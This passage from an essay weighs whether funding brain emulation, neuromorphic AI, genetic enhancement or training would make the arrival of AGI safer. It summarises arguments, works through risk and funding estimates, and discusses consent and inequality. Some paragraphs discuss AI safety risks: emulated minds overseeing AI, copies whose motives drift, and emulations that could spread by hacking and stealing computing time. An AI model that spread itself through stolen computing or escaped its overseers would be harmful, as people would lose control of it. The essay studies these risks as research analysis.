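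Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* calls this kind of link a "technology coupling", when work on one technology tends to produce another, either as a step on the way or as an obvious next use. For example, artificial neural networks began as simplified models of brain cells, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, drew on behaviourist psychology. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom predicted that emulation efforts would probably lead first to neuromorphic AI, then to a crude emulation with a distorted, roughly human mind, and only after that to a faithful copy.

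Bostrom considers neuromorphic AI especially dangerous because its makers could succeed without understanding what they had built. He compares them to a student who passes an exam by copying a classmate's answers. Eth presents the same idea as a J-shaped curve of safety against similarity to the brain. As AI becomes more brain-like, it at first gets messier and harder to align. It inherits compassion and other human motives only when it is very close to a complete copy, and safety then rises steeply. A push for emulation could therefore end at the bottom of the curve, with AI that is less safe than the ordinary AI the world would have had without it.

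That ranking may be out of date. Bostrom compared neuromorphic AI with programs that people design from first principles, but today's leading systems come from training that nobody fully understands. Neuromorphic AI might still be worse, but by less than he supposed.

### Benson-Tilsen's stronger version

Bostrom called the strength of the coupling debatable, since emulation might require good models of small parts of the brain but no theory of how thinking works. Benson-Tilsen's 2026 essay, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, treats the coupling as almost unavoidable. It uses "partial emulation" to mean anything that captures some of what makes human brains powerful, even an accurate long-term model of one neuron. It argues that solving between 5% and 95% of the problems on the way to a full emulation would do harm, and that research would become beneficial only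 near the end. Benson-Tilsen thinks a true human emulation would probably be worth its own risks, and objects only to what researchers would have to produce first.

Benson-Tilsen expects most projects to stop partway because some parts of the brain are much harder to copy than others, and researchers will solve the easy parts first. To avoid partial results, they would need something like a new scanner that produced no data for the first 95% of its development and then everything at once, which he thinks is very unlikely.

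Projects may also be tempted to fill the gaps with machine learning. If a team can't measure how the accountant's neurons change over a week, it can train a neural network to stand in for that process and adjust it until the whole program works well. But many different learning rules could enable the program to master tax law, and the training would favour any that worked, even if it didn't resemble hers. The result might match her for 30 seconds and then slowly become someone else. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary of an earlier part of Bostrom's book, mentions the similar possibility of an emulation that can do some human tasks but is alien in other ways.

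Each gap filled in this way makes the program more capable without making it much more like the accountant. This weakens the main safety argument for emulation, which is that the program's motives come from a known person. The team would also have shown AI companies how to turn a partial emulation into a better AI.

How serious this is depends on what the team trains the replacement to do. A team that trains a model of a neuron to match recordings from real neurons can check the model against new recordings. The team has no comparable check on whether the program's motives are still human if it rewards the program only for doing useful work.

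### Can a project keep the dangerous parts to itself?

A project could try to work in secret until it had a complete emulation. Benson-Tilsen doubts that such a large project could stay secret for many years. Staff would leave, and even the news that a method worked would help others reproduce it.

Steven Byrnes thinks it is impractical to copy the brain without trying to understand it. He points out that the fastest modern computer can't simulate the individual transistors of Pong, a video game from 1972, quickly enough to play it. To make a brain model practical to run, engineers would have to learn which details they could leave out, and an AI company would want that knowledge.

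A project could also leave out long-term learning. But Benson-Tilsen guesses that a copy of the accountant that was accurate for only a minute would be about as useful as the language models we already have.

Some people are already seeking this kind of knowledge. The essay describes Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, where one neuroscientist wants to gather data to help discover the brain's "core algorithm". This supports the prediction that AI developers would use whatever an emulation project found, but it also means they might find it without the project. Benson-Tilsen accepts that if another group had already discovered the dangerous algorithms, an emulation project could add little further danger, and it might be worth racing to finish one. The essay also says its author is not an expert in neuroscience and formed most of these opinions recently.

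### The dispute over brain maps

Byrnes broadly agrees that a project aimed at a complete human emulation would probably do harm. He makes an exception for mapping connectomes, which he defended in a 2023 essay.

Byrnes's argument depends on a theory that the cortex and a few other brain regions run large, general learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain the innate drives that make people hungry, lonely or kind. He wants scientists to understand the drives long before they understand the learning algorithms. Otherwise, developers might build a powerful brain-like learner without knowing how to make it care about anyone. He says nearly all neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms now study the learning regions.

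Researchers would learn little from a connectome about how the cortex learns, because it records what one animal has already learned. It would be similarly hard to work out how a language model was trained from its weights alone. The cortex also uses similar circuits throughout, so the small samples that laboratories already have show most of what a complete map would.

Byrnes thinks the hypothalamus and brainstem contain a few thousand groups of neurons, each with its own function, and that scientists work out what about ten of them do each year. At that rate, 2,000 groups would take two centuries. A brain map would help scientists choose which groups to study, though it would not explain what any group does.

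Stored maps could also help emulation catch up. If human connectomes already existed when somebody worked out the brain's algorithms, emulation might arrive only a little after brain-like AGI. Byrnes doesn't expect emulation to arrive first. An AI developer could use artificial components for whatever was still missing, while an emulation project would have to convert a person's memories into a form that ran well on chips, perhaps with some loss.

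Benson-Tilsen has some sympathy for this exception, and agrees that a map alone would not produce an emulation. But publishing one would probably make partial emulations easier to build. Benson-Tilsen also distrusts the general form of the argument, because AI researchers have often accepted slightly faster progress in exchange for safety knowledge, with bad results. Benson-Tilsen says that some trade of this kind is probably worth making, but that the people making it can't tell which one. Byrnes replies that past failures are a reason to examine each proposal sceptically, not to reject them all in advance.

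They also disagree about priorities. Benson-Tilsen mainly wants to delay AGI. Byrnes thinks a long delay is unlikely, so he would accept a small risk of speeding AI up in return for a better chance of aligning it. Even if Byrnes is right, his argument only supports mapping the brain, especially the regions that control drives, and not funding the rest of an emulation project.

### Would AI arrive days sooner, or years?

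The 2026 memo on emulation and AI risk estimates the size of the spillover from a $100 million investment. It multiplies two fractions:

speed-up = neuroscience's share of AI progress × the investment's share of relevant neuroscience spending.

The memo's central figures are 3% and 7%, which multiply to 0.21% of a year, or about 0.8 days. Its range is 0.2 to 4 days. To estimate neuroscience's share, the memo lists 20 major advances in deep learning. Neuroscience contributed directly to two of them, the original idea of a neural network and a design for recognising images. It had a weak connection to five more and none to the other 13, which include the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The figures come from a rough calculation made with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

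The estimate is convincing for a modest grant but less so for an entire programme. If the effect grows in proportion to spending, the $10 billion that a human emulation might cost would bring AI forward by about 11 weeks, and by more if emulation research helped AI more than other neuroscience has. Benson-Tilsen agrees that neuroscience has contributed little to AI so far, but says this is because scientists do not yet understand much about the brain.

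An average can also hide a rare disaster. A one-in-1,800 chance of bringing AGI forward by five years averages out to one day, but anyone preparing for AGI would lose either nothing or five years. The memo considers such a breakthrough, supposing a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience supplies a missing idea worth five years of AI progress. That would raise neuroscience's share to 10%, and the $100 million would then bring AI forward by two or three days on average.

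Other participants in the discussion of Benson-Tilsen's essay think AI no longer needs help from neuroscience. One argued that leaks from emulation research would change little because AI companies are improving their systems without neuroscience. In this person's view, the companies couldn't use the leaks if governments banned AI research, and without a ban superintelligence would arrive anyway. The same person noted that researchers can record everything that happens inside a language model and still understand little of how it works, so recording neurons might not reveal the brain's algorithms either.

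Benson-Tilsen answers that this undermines the case for emulation. Supporters hope that an emulated person could do something decisive that AI can't yet do. If so, the project must get that ability into a computer some time before the emulation is complete, and the ability could leak to AI developers. If AI already has the ability, a leak does no harm, but the emulation has lost its advantage. During a ban on AI research, emulation projects might also keep producing the discoveries that the ban was meant to stop.

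This reply is incomplete, since an emulation might be useful because people had good reason to trust it, even if AI could do everything the emulation could. An emulation project could then succeed without giving AI developers any new ability, though the copy would have to be very faithful.

Experiments could settle parts of the dispute. Researchers could build a plasticity rule newly discovered in a fly or mouse into an AI system and compare it with the best ordinary method, using the same data and computing power. If such rules repeatedly produced better learners, Benson-Tilsen's warning would look right. If several well-funded companies tried such rules for years and gained nothing, even the memo's 3% would look too high.

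Byrnes's exception needs a different test. Scientists could use a map of the mouse hypothalamus to predict which neurons make a mouse care for its young, then switch those neurons on and off. If scientists found such circuits much faster with maps than with present methods, and AI developers gained nothing from the maps of the cortex, his case would be strong. To test the worry about machine learning, a team could replace part of a fly model with a trained network and see whether its behaviour drifted from that of real flies over several weeks.

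If Benson-Tilsen is right, however, the most informative results would come from research that was already dangerous. Restricting the research to small animals would offer only limited protection, because somebody could take a working model of a mouse's cortex, make it many times larger and train it as an AI.

### Two dangerous changes instead of one

Even a faithful emulation with no leaks might only postpone the danger from AGI. Salamon describes emulation as an unstable state, because if human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can design it faster. Unless people stopped AI research permanently, AGI would follow. Building AGI first might involve only one great danger, since a well-aligned AGI could help manage the arrival of emulations.

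Suppose that going straight to AGI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. For emulation followed by AGI, the combined risk is

1 − (1 − risk from emulation) × (1 − risk from AGI afterwards).

The figures in the table are invented. The last column shows how low the later AGI risk must be for developing emulation first to be safer.

| Risk from emulation | Risk from AGI afterwards | Combined risk | Emulation first is safer if later AGI risk is below |
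|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 16.4% | 15.8% |
| 10% | 12% | 20.8% | 11.1% |
| 10% | 8% | 17.2% | 11.1% |
| 15% | 8% | 21.8% | 5.9% |

In the top two rows, emulations reduce the AGI risk from 20% to 12%. This 8-point reduction outweighs a 5% risk from emulation but not a 10% risk.

We have several reasons to expect AGI to be less dangerous if it comes after emulation. *Superintelligence 27* says that emulations would already be numerous and fast, so a new AI would have less of a lead over the minds trying to control it. The group that built the first emulations might also be far enough ahead of its rivals to develop AGI without rushing. Salamon adds that faster computers would speed up the emulations too, so the AI programs they were testing would not seem to them to keep getting faster.

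Eth also thinks it would be safer for emulation to come first, partly because people could choose to copy unusually able and ethical individuals. If even these emulations could not build a safe AGI, ordinary humans would be less likely to succeed. Emulations could also give an AI much more feedback about human values than living people can. But Eth relies on Hanson's estimate that emulations might think 1,000 times faster than people, which is far above the 2026 memo's limit for early emulations. Eth concedes that if emulations competed for work, firms would select them for profit and might treat AI safeguards as a luxury.

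The risk from emulation itself depends on how operators treat the copies. Bostrom suggests giving each mental improvement to a few copies first, while unmodified copies test them for changes in motives. If the improved copies turned out badly, the others would keep them away from important decisions. But the tests might not work on the improved copies, because the testers could only have checked them on minds no more capable than existing ones.

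The table also assumes that a push for emulation succeeds. Suppose it has a probability s of getting emulation first, with the 16.4% combined risk, and a probability q of producing neuromorphic AI first, with a 30% risk. Otherwise ordinary AGI arrives first, with its 20% risk. The total is

20% − (3.6% × s) + (10% × q).

With these figures, the push lowers the total risk only if success is at least 2.8 times as likely as neuromorphic AI. If each has a 10% chance, the total risk rises to 20.6%. Benson-Tilsen thinks partial results are much more likely than complete ones. If so, the ratio would be far below 2.8, and the push would raise the total risk.

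### When would promoting emulation make sense?

Bostrom concluded that emulation would probably be a safer first step than AI, but that the overall effect was unclear once the later change to AGI was included. According to *Superintelligence 27*, he thought promoting emulation looked better for someone who:

- doubts that humans can work out how to control AGI;
- worries less about neuromorphic AI, a second transition, and a world with many competing powers;
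- expects emulation and AI to become possible at about the same time;
- wants superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late.

The timing condition matters because speeding up emulation can change which technology comes first only if the two would otherwise arrive at about the same time. If emulation were certain to come first anyway, hurrying it would just leave less time to prepare. If AGI is far ahead, extra money for emulation won't change the order. Current forecasts have AGI arriving well before emulation, so this condition probably fails unless AI progress stalls or governments hold it back.

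The first two views are also hard to hold together. Someone who doubts that humans can control AGI has to believe that emulated humans would do much better. Otherwise, the second transition will be as frightening as going straight to AGI. 80,000 Hours gives a shorter version of the conditions, saying that emulation research could be extremely valuable if other forms of AI look very dangerous and the research makes emulation substantially more likely to come first.

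Eth adds that funders should support only work that speeds up emulation more than neuromorphic AI. Eth favors nanoscale probes, devices small enough to study what happens inside synapses in a living brain. Eth thinks emulation probably can't succeed without them, because much of the brain's processing happens at that scale. But Eth also expects the probes to advance neuroscience in general, which would help neuromorphic AI too. Better scanning looks like a safer choice than better theories of learning, but an emulation project can do little with a scan until somebody has those theories.

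### Timing, theft and openness

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that the risk from emulation itself probably depends on the order in which the supporting technologies arrive. They also conclude that emulation would be safer sooner, while computers are slower, because its effects would be more gradual. If the price of computing halves every three years, a budget that pays for 100 emulations in one year will pay for about 1,000 ten years later. The argument for emulation sooner conflicts with Bostrom's preference for more time to prepare. A later start would allow better laws and safety tests, but more emulations could appear before anyone had experience with the first few.

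They also suggest, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. Many scans would then be waiting when the models were ready, so the initial population of emulations would be larger. A larger population might prevent copies of one or two people from dominating, but it would also make the change more sudden, which an early start was meant to avoid.

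Eckersley and Sandberg's analysis depends heavily on computer security. An emulation needs processors to live and work, so stolen computing time would be worth roughly as much to it as land and labour are to a state. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can protect their machines. If processing time is easy to steal, a group of copies could expand by hacking, and governments might attack each other's data centres before losing control of their own.

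Early emulations would be hard to steal. At the 2026 memo's figure of about 3.5 million gigabytes per brain, a thief with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would need more than a month to copy one and tens of thousands of chips to run it. A hacker who took over the computers already running an emulation would avoid both problems. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 ways AI could affect computer attack and defence, but finds no single answer to which side will gain, so Eckersley and Sandberg's main question remains open.

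The answer affects whether scientists should publish emulation research. Eckersley and Sandberg think openness would make emulation safer if the computers are secure, and possibly more dangerous if they are not. They tentatively favour open research and free software. Benson-Tilsen's argument is a reason not to publish even if every computer is secure, because AI companies could read the published work. A project could compromise by publishing its scanning methods and keeping its plasticity rules private, but other scientists would then find it much harder to check whether its emulations were faithful.

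## Is either worth funding if advanced AI arrives first?

Most forecasts put AGI ahead of both emulation and strong enhancement, so a donor has to ask what use either would be once AGI exists. Carl Shulman has argued in an online discussion that advanced AGI could develop emulation quickly, while enhanced people could keep up with AGI for only a few weeks or months, because AI research would keep improving the machines and human brains would stay much the same. On this view, enhancement helps mainly if many people have it before AGI arrives and can use it to make better early decisions, such as how to align the first system.

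If AGI arrives in 2030 and finishes the remaining work on emulation in two years, the first emulation would run in 2032. Even if AGI also perfected iterated embryo selection by 2032, the first children would not turn 25 until about 2058. Present forecasts put the two technologies only a few years apart, but in this scenario the gap would be about 25 years. A method that worked on adults would close the gap, but Shulman too thinks one would be hard to find.

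### How soon after AGI could emulation follow?

The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives the most detailed estimate. It assumes that superintelligent AI does all the thinking, including designing the experiments and tracing the neurons. Only laboratory work remains, and most of it has to happen in a fixed order.

| Step | Time needed | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
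| Working out how neurons respond and learn | 3–12 months | Lab-grown neurons take 1–3 months to mature, and the work needs two to four batches |
| Testing the method on mice | 2–4 months | Each correction takes weeks or months |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 months | Preparing the tissue takes several weeks |

These steps add up to 7 to 20 months. The memo gives about six months as a very optimistic estimate and says the work could easily take more than 12. Its opening summary suggests several years rather than several months.

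More money would speed up only some of this work. Technicians would cut the brain into about 1.2 million blocks of a cubic millimetre each. Each block has to soak in gel, set, swell, go through the gel a second time and then absorb antibodies. This takes four or five days, mostly spent waiting. A project with more money could treat more blocks at once, but the gel would take just as long to set.

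Imaging speeds up with more equipment. If 16,000 microscopes take a year, 64,000 take three months. But manufacturers now make only a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year, so the project would have to start building factories before anyone knew exactly what the scan had to record.

The memo's author doubts that a superintelligence could find a quicker way to scan a brain, because the information is spread through the whole brain in details about 15 nanometres across. One X-ray method needs no slicing, but so far it has worked only on specks of tissue, and at its present speed it would take millions of years to scan a human brain. AI has more room to speed up research into how neurons learn. Computers can already simulate the molecules in a small part of a neuron, at 1,000 to 10,000 times the cost of a physical measurement, and AI might make those simulations far cheaper. Somebody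 would still have to grow at least one batch of real neurons to check the results.

The estimate is weakest on what a superintelligence could not do. The author admits to not having looked very hard for alternatives, so it may be too long. It may also be too short, because it assumes superintelligence, and an AGI that only matched human scientists would take longer to work out the theory. A careful team might also want to test the method on monkeys, or compare an emulated mouse with living mice over a mouse's lifespan of about two years.

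### Emulations and AI as workers

By the time an emulation could start work, AI would have had another year or more to improve. The 20,000 chips that run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a current leading AI model, at 8 to 16 chips each. Even if future models needed 100 chips each, the same chips could run 200 copies.

Suppose an official wants a 2,000-word briefing that would take a person three hours to write. By the memo's figures, an AI company would charge between three and nine cents for the text alone. An emulation at $40,000 an hour would cost $120,000 at human speed, or $24,000 at five times human speed. The AI may also produce many pages of reasoning and several drafts before it gets the briefing right, but a hundred times as much text would still cost less than $10.

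Cheaper chips would not close this gap, because they would make AI cheaper too. A smaller program trained to imitate the emulation probably could not compete with AI either. Much of a brain's activity has nothing to do with abstract thought, and a faithful imitation would reproduce the brain's inefficiencies.

So emulation would be useful after AGI only for jobs that need a human, or one particular human. The tax accountant's clients, for example, might insist on her. More importantly, people might want trusted emulations to oversee AI, or might study an emulation as a working example of human values. The memo's author finds both uses weak because living people with AI tools could do the oversight for much less, and researchers can already interview living people about their values. An emulation could also show what a person would come to believe after decades of reflection, but early emulations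 are less likely to get long-term change right than any other part of a person.

AGI would have done much of the work of building the emulation, a further problem that the memo does not raise. If people don't trust the AGI, they have little reason to trust an emulated overseer that it designed.

### If the world stopped developing AI

According to the memo, early work on emulation could matter in one situation. Governments recognise that more powerful AI is too dangerous and agree to a worldwide halt, but AI is already good enough to help build emulations. During the halt, emulated people do something that makes it safer to resume. However, the halt could collapse before the emulations are ready.

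Suppose emulation would be ready T months into the halt if a donor had paid for early research, and D months later if not. The donation changes the outcome only if the halt collapses between those two dates. If the halt has a constant monthly chance h of collapsing, the probability of that is about

e^(−hT) × (1 − e^(−hD)),

where e is about 2.718. The first part is the chance that the halt lasts T months, and the second is the chance that it then collapses within the next D months. For a small D, the result is close to hD × e^(−hT). It is largest when h = 1/T, which means that the halt lasts, on average, as long as the work takes. The donation then helps with a probability of at most

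D/(eT).

The memo takes T as 12 months and D as 0.3 months (about nine days), which gives 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%. The figure is lower if the halt is either more or less durable than this calculation assumes.

| Average length of the halt | Chance that it lasts 12 months | Chance that nine days make the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | 0.17% |
| 1 year | 37% | 0.91% |
| 10 years | 90% | 0.23% |
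| 100 years | 99% | 0.02% |

If the halt is very stable, emulation will be ready in time anyway, and if it is very unstable, nine days won't make a difference. The memo uses 0.3% in the rest of its calculation because the halt is unlikely to last exactly as long as it would need to for early research to be most useful.

### What $100 million would buy

The memo's nine-day figure is the product of two guesses: how much time emulation research done before AGI would save afterwards, and what share of that research a donor would fund. If AGI is five years away, all the research done before then would save one month, because AI would redo most of it. A donor who gave $100 million would have paid for about 30% of the research, and so would have saved 0.3 months. If AGI is ten years away, the field would have time to do more research, which would save two months, but the donor's share would fall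 to 15%, which again gives 0.3 months.

The full calculation multiplies four numbers:

- a 10% chance that emulations would reduce the danger in a way that nothing cheaper could
- a 10% chance, if so, that world politics allows a halt
- a 0.3% chance that the time saved makes the difference
- a fall of 10 percentage points in the risk of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something about as bad and as permanent, if the emulations are ready in time.

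By the memo's calculation, a $100 million donation lowers the risk by about three in a million. The memo also gives figures for a smaller and a larger donation.

| Donation | Time saved | Fall in risk | Cost of each one-in-a-million reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 4–5 days | 1.5 in a million | $7 million |
| $100 million | 9 days | 3 in a million | $33 million |
| $1 billion | 15 days | 5 in a million | $200 million |

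Large donations do badly because the field is too small to use them. A billion dollars is 10 to 50 times what it now spends in a year, and new laboratories take years to build. The memo concludes that, compared with other ways of making AI safer, $100 million would probably not be worth spending and $10 million might be. If $100 million saved three in a million of the world's eight billion people, or 24,000 lives, it would cost about $4,000 per life, which would be respectable for a health charity.

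Nobody has good evidence for either of the 10% chances or for the 10-point fall in risk. If both chances were 30%, the benefit would be nine times as large. The estimate of time saved matters even more, because it could plausibly be wrong by a factor of 20. If researchers worked out the rules of plasticity before AGI and cut the wait from 12 months to six, the chance that the time saved would make the difference would rise from 0.9% to 24% for a halt that lasted a year on average. The memo also ranks this as the most valuable preparation, but the least likely to succeed early, because it may need AI so capable that AGI would already be close.

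The date of the halt also matters. If governments stopped AI before it could do neuroscience, emulation might need 20 more years of human work, and AI would not redo what people had already done. A two-year head start could then have up to a 3.7% chance of helping. That is four times the memo's best case, but the halt would have to last for decades.

The calculation also leaves out the harm the research might do by helping AI developers. By the memo's central estimate, the same $100 million would bring AGI forward by 0.8 days. The author treats this as negligible, but the benefit is also tiny. If an extra year to prepare for AGI would lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, losing 0.8 days would raise it by 22 in a million, about seven times the benefit. The donation does more good than harm only if an extra year would lower the risk by less than about 0.14 percentage points,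 and most people who want a halt would put that figure far higher.

### The same test for enhancement and training

Strong enhancement needs a much longer halt than emulation does. The table uses the same model of a halt that might collapse at any time. It assumes that AI can help finish emulation in a year, that children from ordinary embryo selection take 25 years to become researchers, and that iterated selection takes 40 years to produce researchers, including the time to develop the method.

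| Average length of the halt | Lasts 1 year (emulation) | Lasts 25 years (embryo selection) | Lasts 40 years (iterated selection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 61% | Less than 0.001% | Practically zero |
| 10 years | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| 25 years | 96% | 37% | 20% |
| 50 years | 98% | 61% | 45% |

Spending early on embryo selection has one advantage over spending early on emulation. AI can repeat a neuroscientist's experiments, but it can't make a child conceived in 2035 as old as one conceived in 2030. Starting five years sooner therefore saves the full five years, and with a 25-year wait, the chance that this makes the difference could be up to about 7%. However, the gain per child is only a few IQ points. Iterated selection could produce much larger gains, but AI could partly redo the laboratory research it depends on.

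Slow AI progress would serve the same purpose as a halt. Benson-Tilsen considers a pause important but also thinks nobody is justified in being confident that timelines are short. Even Erdil's median estimate of 2040 for full automation, one of the later recent forecasts, is 15 years before children selected in 2030 would start work.

Training can help people who are already in their jobs. A one-hour forecasting course for 5,000 officials would use about $500,000 of staff time at $100 an hour and could finish within months. If AGI arrived in 2028, those officials would already be using what they learned to judge safety tests and negotiate with other governments. The memo's 10% chance that a halt is politically possible depends on such people, and of the three investments, only training could improve their decisions in time.

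The benefit may be small, since the forecasting experiments did not test decisions like these and AI can now answer ordinary forecasting questions as well as the best people. Officials might gain more from learning when to rely on an AI's forecast than from learning to make their own. A government could test the course by giving it to half its offices, chosen at random, and comparing the quality of the two groups' decisions over the next year. If AI progress stalled and emulation never arrived, better judgement would still help the officials, and people with more schooling would still have its other benefits.

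### Who is paying for what

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation. The field attracts only modest private money. Eon Systems, the company behind the virtual fly, raised $3.5 million in an early funding round, according to Untapped Ventures, one of its investors.

Connectomics gets more support, mostly from public bodies and medical charities that want to understand brains and disease. The new map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord covers 166,700 neurons in tissue the size of a poppy seed, which seven electron microscopes took a year to image. Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* lists Britain's Medical Research Council, the Wellcome Trust and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute among the map's funders.

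In September 2026 the US National Science Foundation announced a five-year, $19 million project to build a shared imaging centre at the University of Vermont, in partnership with the University of California San Diego. The first studies will include single-celled organisms and the eyes of sharks and other animals, according to NEPM's *UVM receives $19M grant to create a national neuroscience hub* (2026). Davi Bock, who leads the project, wants to help other scientists with smaller comparative studies instead of attempting another giant connectome, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). The centre has no plans for emulation, though cheaper imaging would help emulation in the long run.

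A project's name can also be misleading. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes the Stanford Digital Brain Project, which private donors are funding with an undisclosed sum. Researchers plan to collect about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on the scans. The scans measure blood flow in the brain and magnetic fields outside the head, in far too little detail for an emulation.

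Much more money goes to brain-inspired AI than to brain emulation. The Astera Institute, a Californian non-profit, has committed more than $1 billion to brain-inspired AGI over the next decade, according to *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* (McCaleb, 2026). That is about $100 million a year, several times the memo's estimate for the whole field of emulation. The institute has promised at least another $600 million for research on how the brain produces thought and experience, according to *Neuroscientist Doris Tsao joins Astera to lead its new neuroscience program* (Astera Institute, 2025). People who fear neuromorphic AI should probably worry more about these programmes than about a small emulation laboratory.

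Most private money for enhancement goes to brain implants. Investors have put more than $2 billion into the six main American companies, according to Bloomberg's *Neuralink Rival Science Raises $230 Million for Eye Implant* (2026). Most of the near-term products are for patients. Merge Labs, co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, has the more ambitious aim of linking human brains with AI. It raised $252 million in January, according to Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026).

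Donors who want enhancement because of AI have far less to spend. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, held a 2026 grant round of an estimated $2–4 million for "human self-enhancement and empowerment". The fund expected to announce its recommendations by the end of November, but does not appear to have published any by early December.

The fund's announcement describes enhancement as a way for humans to keep pace with AI. That is hard to reconcile with Shulman's argument unless something slows AI down. Benson-Tilsen, one of the advisers recommending grants in the round, has said genetic methods look most likely to work and that emulation looks too dangerous to support without new arguments for its safety.

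### When each investment makes sense

Training is easier to justify than brain emulation, because it costs little and its value doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. The best use of new money would be trials with people who make important decisions, such as regulators and the staff of AI companies. New money shouldn't go to brain-training games, since better-designed trials have found almost no general benefit from them. Funders should stop paying for training if the new trials improve quiz scores but not decisions, or if AI advisers give untrained officials the same benefit.

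Funding strong enhancement makes sense for someone who sees a real chance that AGI is at least 25 years away, either because progress is slow or because governments halt development. It does not make sense as a way to make AI safer for someone who expects AGI by 2030 and no government halt, though parents might still value the reduction in disease. A donor could do the most good by funding research that companies neglect, such as checking the epigenetic marks on lab-grown eggs, rather than giving a few million dollars to implant companies that hardly need it.

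The conditions for emulation are harder to meet. The donor needs to expect a halt, or a long wait for AGI, and the research must save months while giving little help to AI developers. The last two requirements conflict. Working out the rules of plasticity would save the most time, but AI companies could also use that knowledge most easily. Better microscopes would help those companies less, but by the memo's reasoning they would save almost no time, because an AGI could organise their manufacture while the experiments on neurons continued. A small grant for work on flies or fish could still be reasonable if the donor thinks AI has little left to learn from brains.

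Donors also have reasons to fund brain models that are unrelated to AI risk. Schons writes in the Asimov Press essay that reducing that risk was the original motive for studying emulation, but the speed of AI progress has made this reason less certain. Schons now puts more weight on science and medicine, such as running some experiments on a model before trying them on living brains. A donor persuaded by this should compare the work with other medical research, and has no reason to hurry towards a human emulation.

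Funding several of these at once suits a donor who is unsure when AGI will come, but it spreads the risk less than it seems to. Strong enhancement and early emulation research are both useful mainly if AI development stops or slows for a long time, so funding both hedges little more than funding one. Funding training alongside either one is a better hedge, since training brings benefits early.

Someone who expects AGI within a few years and sees no prospect of a halt has good reason to fund neither emulation nor strong enhancement. The memo's author expects emulation funding to have almost no useful effect in that case, and the money could go to alignment research or to making a halt possible. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* gives another reason to fund no emulation work, arguing that a project that makes progress is much more likely to stop partway, having helped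 AI developers, than to finish. A cheaper option is to pay somebody to study whether anyone should work on emulation. 80,000 Hours thinks this research may be extremely valuable, and knew of nobody doing it full time. A researcher paid $100,000 would cost a thousandth of the $100 million donation each year.

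## What would each order mean for the people involved?

Donors mostly judge enhancement and emulation by how each would affect everyone else's safety. But a selected child or an emulated accountant would have her own interests, and so would the people who missed out on these technologies.

| | Training | Genetic enhancement | Emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who consents? | Adults for themselves; parents and the state for children | Parents, never the child | The person scanned, but nobody can ask the copy |
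| Who benefits, and when? | The student, within months or years | The child, while growing up; society, after about 25 years | The owner, once the copy can work; the copy, if its life is good |
| Can anyone undo it? | Partly; a course can stop, but habits last | No, and the child may pass the genes on | The copy can return to a backup, but the scanned brain is gone |
| Who gains power? | Whoever gets the best teaching | Families with early access | Hardware owners, and people with many copies |

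### The consent of future children

A lack of consent can't be what makes embryo selection worse than schooling, because nobody asks young children for permission to teach them to read either. Bostrom and Sandberg (2009), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, point out that small children can't evaluate what they learn at school, that older students absorb much of it unconsciously, and that the effects can last for life.

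Reversibility is a better reason to treat them differently, since a school can drop a bad course but embryo selection can't be undone. Still, it is hard to say that selection harmed the child, because without it her parents would have had a different child. But if an edit damages an embryo that would otherwise have become a healthy child, it harms that child in the ordinary sense.

The philosopher Hans Jonas feared that genetic choice would be a tyranny of the living over the unborn. Defenders reply that a child is no freer if chance picks her genes. According to Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar once proposed a test under which parents may enhance their children if this enriches the children's life plans instead of constraining them. A few extra IQ points would probably pass. A programme that produced children specifically to solve AI alignment might not,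 because they would grow up with a job they had never agreed to do. Governments could partly answer this objection by offering the method to parents in general and leaving the children free to choose their own careers.

Adults can decide for themselves about drugs and implants. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest allowing enhancements that are no riskier than smoking or mountain climbing, or issuing licences to people who show they understand the risks. They admit a demanding licence test could exclude people of low ability, who may have the most to gain.

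### Unequal access and the limits of fairness

Rich families could buy enhancement first and add to their existing advantages, though Bostrom and Sandberg argue that this depends on whether it turns out to be expensive, like good schools, or cheap, like caffeine. Enhancement might even narrow the gap in ability, because some drug studies tentatively suggest that low performers gain more. This wouldn't apply to embryo selection, which by the usual formula adds as many points for able parents as for anyone else.

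Bostrom and Sandberg think the benefits to society might justify subsidies for the poor, as with education. Benson-Tilsen gives a price of $100,000 a child for one laboratory method. At that price, covering all of the roughly 3.6 million American births each year would cost about $360 billion annually. A rich country could raise that much if the gains were as large as advocates hope.

However, no subsidy could help people who are already born. Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, warns of an "enhanced rat race" in which each generation of enhanced people loses out to the next. Genetic scores are improving quickly enough to make this plausible. The 2026 score gives roughly twice the gain of the 2022 one, though the difference is still under four IQ points. Nobody would notice a difference that small at a job interview, but a 50-point gap between an older and a younger sister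 would be obvious.

Competition could also make enhancement wasteful. If it only helped people compete for good jobs, everyone could pay for it and gain no advantage over anyone else. Bostrom and Sandberg answer that a good memory is worth having even if everyone has one, and that more capable people solve problems for others. They accept that employers might pressure people to enhance themselves, and compare this to literacy, which governments make compulsory and few people resent. The comparison works only if the enhancement is about as safe as learning to read.

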